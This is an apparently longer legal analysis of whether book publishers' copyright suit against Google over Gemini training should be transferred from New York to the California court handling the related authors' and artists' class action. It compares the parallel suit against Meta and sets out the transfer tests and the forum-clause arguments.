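So far, the two sides have argued before Judge Preska only about which court should hear the Gemini suit. Google wants to move it to the Northern District of California, where authors and artists have been suing the company over AI training since July 2023. Hachette and Cengage tried to join that case before filing their own, and Google now cites that attempt against them.

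### The authors' and artists' case

The California case began as a proposed class action for everyone in the United States who owned the copyright in a work Google had used as training data. Judge Martínez-Olguín, the first judge to hear it, dismissed an amended complaint, citing concerns that Judge Chhabria had raised in another case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The authors continued with a revised complaint, and the court combined their case with *Zhang v. Google*, which visual artists had filed in April 2024.

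Judge Eumi Lee, who now has the case, struck out the plaintiffs' class definition in April 2025 because it was "fail-safe", meaning that people belong to the class only if they win (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee strikes fail safe class allegations v Google in AI lawsuit*, 2025). If a class consists of everyone whose copyright Google infringed, and Google wins, the class has no members and the ruling binds nobody. Judge Lee approved a definition that avoids this problem. It covers people and companies based in the United States that owned the copyright in any work Google used to train its generative models. It excludes foreign owners and works that Google copied but never trained on.

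In September 2025 Judge Lee narrowed the case again. She dismissed the claims over ten models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, and she dismissed every claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet. The claims over Gemini survived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The plaintiffs had already filed several versions of their complaint, and she refused to let them amend it again.

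The authors and artists asked the judge to certify a class in October 2025. She heard argument on 20 February 2026 and paused discovery until she decides. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*, a running record of the case, still listed no decision in September. She had probably not ruled later that month, when the textbook authors asked to lead part of the proposed class.

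### Hachette and Cengage ask to join

On 15 January 2026, after the arguments over class certification had been written, Hachette and Cengage asked to join the California case as representatives of publishers. They cited ten books that they said Google had misused, including works by Turow and N.K. Jemisin, according to Insurance Journal's *Publishers Seek to Join Lawsuit Against Google Over AI Training* (2026). The International Publishers Association points out in *Copyright updates AI copyright case in the US* that hundreds of publishing houses would become members of the class if Judge Lee certified it, but no publisher was leading the case. The two companies told the court that a class without publishers "risks arguments unmade and necessary evidence missing", and that the authors who had started the suit welcomed them, according to the Association of American Publishers.

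Google (2026) objected mainly to the timing. The deadline for adding parties had passed in December 2024, and discovery was due to close within weeks. Google said Hachette had known about the case since at least March 2025, when Google subpoenaed it for records about Steven Almond, one of the authors suing. Hachette had published some of Almond's books. The publishers replied that Google had misstated the law on timeliness.

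In the same brief, Google argued that a class was unsuitable because a court would have to decide several issues individually, including whether the time limit for suing had passed. The three-year limit might run out sooner for a large publisher that received a subpoena than for a novelist who never heard of the case.

Google also told Judge Lee that the publishers had no need to join, because they could "file their own case". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Google opposes Cengage Learning and Hachette Book Group’s attempt to intervene late* (2026) notes that Google might win this argument and then face a second lawsuit. Similarly, when Judge Lee earlier refused to let the music publisher Concord add a claim about pirated books to its suit against Anthropic, Concord put the claim in a new suit.

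At the February hearing, the publishers' lawyer conceded that if Judge Lee did not certify a class, the case "probably isn't the lane for publishers". The judge replied that this sounded "like you're hedging your bets again" and called that problematic, according to the transcript Google (2026) quoted in July.

Judge Lee never ruled on the request. Nearly five months after the hearing, the publishers filed the Gemini suit in New York and asked to withdraw from California. She let them withdraw in August and refused to make them pay Google's legal costs. But she was concerned that they had filed "3,000 miles away", a tactic she said would "surely duplicate efforts and waste judicial and party resources". ChatGPT Is Eating the World published the order in *Judge Lee denies attorneys’ fee to Google after Cengage, Hachette withdraw motion* (2026). The remark helps Google because Judge Lee knows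 the older case well, but only Judge Preska can decide whether to send the new one to California.

### The publishers' suit against Meta

By July the same plaintiffs were already disputing where another case should be heard. On 5 May 2026, all five, together with Macmillan and McGraw Hill, had sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the same New York court. The two suits are similar in many ways, but the plaintiffs say Google and Meta obtained the books differently.

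| | Meta suit | Gemini suit |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Meta and Mark Zuckerberg | Google LLC |
| Models | Llama | Gemini and its predecessors |
| Alleged sources | Pirate libraries and web scrapes | Google Books and other Google services, and web scrapes |
| Claim of contributing to infringement by others | Yes | No |
| Claim of removing copyright information | Yes | Yes |

The plaintiffs accuse Meta of torrenting pirated collections, according to beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026). Torrenting is a way of sharing large files in which downloaders usually also upload pieces of the file to others, so a company that torrents a pirate library may help spread the books as well as copy them. The plaintiffs do not accuse Google of torrenting.

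Meta asked on 26 June to move its case to California, where Judge Chhabria had been handling *Kadrey* since 2023. Authors Alliance thought Meta had a strong argument because the two cases overlapped so much (*Elsevier is Suing Meta For Whom?*, 2026). Judge Castel of the New York court ordered the move on 25 September.

The order led the plaintiffs in *Hobbs v. Meta*, another proposed class action in New York, to agree a week later to move too. They are authors who complain that Meta torrented books from the pirate libraries LibGen and Anna's Archive. PayAuthors' *Joint letter* (2026) reports that they still saw strong reasons to stay in New York but agreed to move "for reasons of efficiency". Judge Chhabria found the publishers' suit related to *Kadrey* on 22 October, and on 28 October he made the same finding about *Hobbs* and two other suits by authors, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria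 finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

The publishers themselves had asked for the October ruling, with Meta's agreement. They argued that keeping the cases before one judge would avoid duplicated work and conflicting results (PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned to Judge* (2026)). Google had made almost the same argument to Judge Preska two months earlier. The publishers can say that they had opposed the transfer and made the request only because it had happened, but they will find it harder to argue to Judge Preska that duplication does not matter.

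### The two legal tests

Google wrote to Judge Preska on 4 August to ask for a conference about a motion it planned to file. Some New York judges require this step before a motion. Two sets of rules apply to the request, and they treat a close case differently.

The general rule, section 1404(a) of the federal judicial code, allows a judge to move a case "for the convenience of parties and witnesses, in the interest of justice". The new court must be one where the plaintiffs could have sued, which is easy to show here because Google has its headquarters in the Northern District of California. The judge then considers where the witnesses and documents are, where the events happened, which court the plaintiffs chose and whether a move would save work. In the Second Circuit, the side that wants to move needs clear and convincing evidence, so a case normally stays where it is if the considerations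 are evenly balanced. *D. Mass. Patent Litigation Update* (Berntsen and Wang, 2026) reports that a judge in Massachusetts refused to move a patent suit involving Meta to Northern California.

The other rule, known as the first-filed rule, concerns competing lawsuits. If two federal courts have substantially similar cases, the court that got the first one usually has priority, unless convenience favours the second court or there are special circumstances. An even balance favours the older case. Google's reply letter of 10 August, *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference* (2026), quotes a 2008 Second Circuit decision to that effect.

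Whether the first-filed rule or only section 1404(a) applies could matter a great deal, because the plaintiffs had told Judge Preska that the usual considerations "favor this District or are neutral". If only section 1404(a) applied, neutral considerations would be enough for them. Google argues that under the first-filed rule, the plaintiffs have conceded that they lose.

### Are the two cases similar enough?

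Google says both suits are about its training of the same models. The five plaintiffs, or the authors they publish, also belong to the class that the California plaintiffs have proposed. For example, Almond is suing in California over his books, some of which Hachette has published, so Google could face claims over the same book in two courts.

The plaintiffs answered that some of their claims fall outside the California case. They are suing over works that Google copied but did not use for training, over journal articles, over American copyrights that foreigners own, and over missing copyright notices. Google replied that a second suit can be broader than the first and still be substantially similar, and that each of these claims "arises from the same process" of training.

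That is true of the third count, on copying during training, where the overlap is almost complete, but it is less convincing for the first count. In January, Google opposed the publishers' request partly because the California case does not cover works Google acquired but never trained on. It said their claims would make "a new case altogether" and force it to restart its investigation. In August, it told Judge Preska that the publishers' case should not "begin anew", because the California record already covered the conduct they were challenging.

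Google can partly reconcile the two positions. In January the publishers wanted to enter a case whose discovery was about to close, whereas a transferred suit could keep its own schedule and still use the existing evidence. But Google told Judge Lee that the claims were very different, and the plaintiffs can quote that statement.

Another difficulty for Google is that Judge Lee may refuse to certify a class. Google has asked her to refuse, arguing partly that owners have a "realistic alternative" in suing individually. If she does, the older case might continue with only a few authors and artists, and Google would have trouble arguing that it covers Hachette's and Elsevier's claims. Google's first-filed argument is therefore stronger until she decides.

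### Where the witnesses and evidence are

Google says that the technical records, the evidence about training and the people who built Gemini are in California. It also says the lawyers there have spent more than 18 months on discovery, so depositions, documents and rules for protecting confidential material already exist. Moving the suit would let the new plaintiffs use that work.

Google wrote that the plaintiffs "feature information about Google Books" that came out of discovery in the California case. It did not say which of the Gemini complaint's quotations from internal documents it meant, but the statement directly supports the view that at least some of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the older case. It also helps Google show that the two cases overlap.

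The plaintiffs told Judge Preska that New York is "the historic center of U.S. publishing". They pointed out that Google has employees there, some of whom work on generative AI or licensing, and that the New York courts decided the Google Books case. Google replied that three of the five plaintiffs are not based in New York, that the proposed class is worldwide and that the Google Books case was more than a decade ago. It added that when Hachette and Cengage wanted to join the California case, they said a substantial part of the events happened in California.

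Google is probably right that most of the witnesses on training are in California. But the case will also need witnesses who can explain publishing contracts, sales and licensing, and many of them work in New York. Since the documents are largely electronic, their location should matter less than where people would have to testify. The statement Hachette and Cengage made in January shows that California is a permissible place for the case, which nobody seriously disputes, but it doesn't show that New York is unsuitable.

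### Contracts that name a court

Google relies on forum clauses, which are contract terms that set where the parties must bring a dispute. It told Judge Preska that it has agreements with named plaintiffs that set California as the forum, and that the plaintiffs had not denied this. In its reply, Google did not identify the contracts, quote the clauses or explain which of the four counts they would cover.

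A forum clause that applies to a dispute can largely determine which court hears it. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the Supreme Court held that judges should enforce a valid forum clause in all but exceptional cases, without considering which court would be more convenient for the parties. internetcases' *New Jersey court sends OKLegal.com suit against Meta to California* describes a March 2026 ruling that enforced such a clause. When the plaintiff opened an Instagram account, it accepted terms of use that required it to sue in Northern California, so the judge sent the case there.

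It is unclear whether a clause in a publishing contract that specifies where disputes must be heard covers a copyright claim. In *Phillips v. Audio Active* (2007), a musician's recording contract required disputes arising out of it to be heard in England. The Second Circuit enforced the clause against his contract claim but not his copyright claims, because he owned those rights as a songwriter and did not need the contract to prove them. Hachette could make the same argument about its ebooks. Google would have a stronger response if its clause also covered disputes that merely relate to the agreement, especially if it plans to argue that the agreement allowed the copying.

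Even a broad clause might not cover every claim in the suit. It would apply much more clearly to files that a publisher supplied under the contract than to text that Google allegedly took from pirate sites through Common Crawl, and it would not bind owners who never signed anything. The plaintiffs mentioned a licence of their own that specifies New York courts. Google objected that they had neither identified it, nor said whether any of them was a party to it, nor argued that it covered their claims.

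### What each side would gain

If the case moved to California, the Second Circuit's decisions would no longer bind the judge. Google would be free of the decisions on licence fees and digital lending, but it could no longer rely on the Google Books ruling as binding precedent, which would limit its gain. It would probably still prefer the court that decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

Control of the case may matter as much as the law. Authors Alliance called the transfer fight in the Meta suit "fundamentally a battle for control over the litigation". It thought the publishers chose New York because it was their home and suing there would raise Meta's costs, while Meta wanted lower costs and a court it already knew. The same reasons apply in the Google suit. Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier lead their own proposed class in New York and can press for new evidence about Google Books there, but in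 California they might have to accommodate authors and artists whose lawyers have run the older case for years.

The lawyers also have a financial interest, since courts pay class lawyers out of the money they recover for the class. In July, Google, their opponent, accused the publishers' lawyers of trying to take over the California case to get a share of the fees. It cited Judge Alsup, who objected in December 2025 that some of the same lawyers had inserted themselves into the Anthropic case after he certified the class and then asked for payment.

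A single court would also reduce Google's risk of inconsistent rulings and make it easier to settle with authors and publishers together. With two class actions, Google might have to negotiate twice over the same books. Discovery in the older California case has been on hold since February, so the litigation could move more slowly there, which may suit Google as the defendant.

### The hearing in October

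Judge Preska heard argument on the transfer on 8 October, after Judge Castel had sent the publishers' other suit to California and the *Hobbs* authors had followed. She reserved her decision, and the court's brief record of the hearing does not indicate her view, according to PayAuthors. No ruling on the transfer has been found since.

She does not have to follow Judge Castel. The Meta suits overlapped closely with *Kadrey*, since all concerned Llama and pirated books, while much of the Gemini suit concerns files that Google got from publishers. Even so, his order makes a transfer more likely, because he sits on the same court and had just transferred a case by the same plaintiffs about the same kind of conduct.

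If the suit moves, it will probably go to Judge Lee. In September she took over EVOX Productions' suit against Google, although EVOX objected. That left the Gemini suit as the only one of its kind against Google that was not before her, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee relates EVOX Productions’ suit v. Google to In re Google* (2026). She could keep the publishers' claims separate or combine them with the older case, and she would have to decide how much of the existing evidence the publishers could use.
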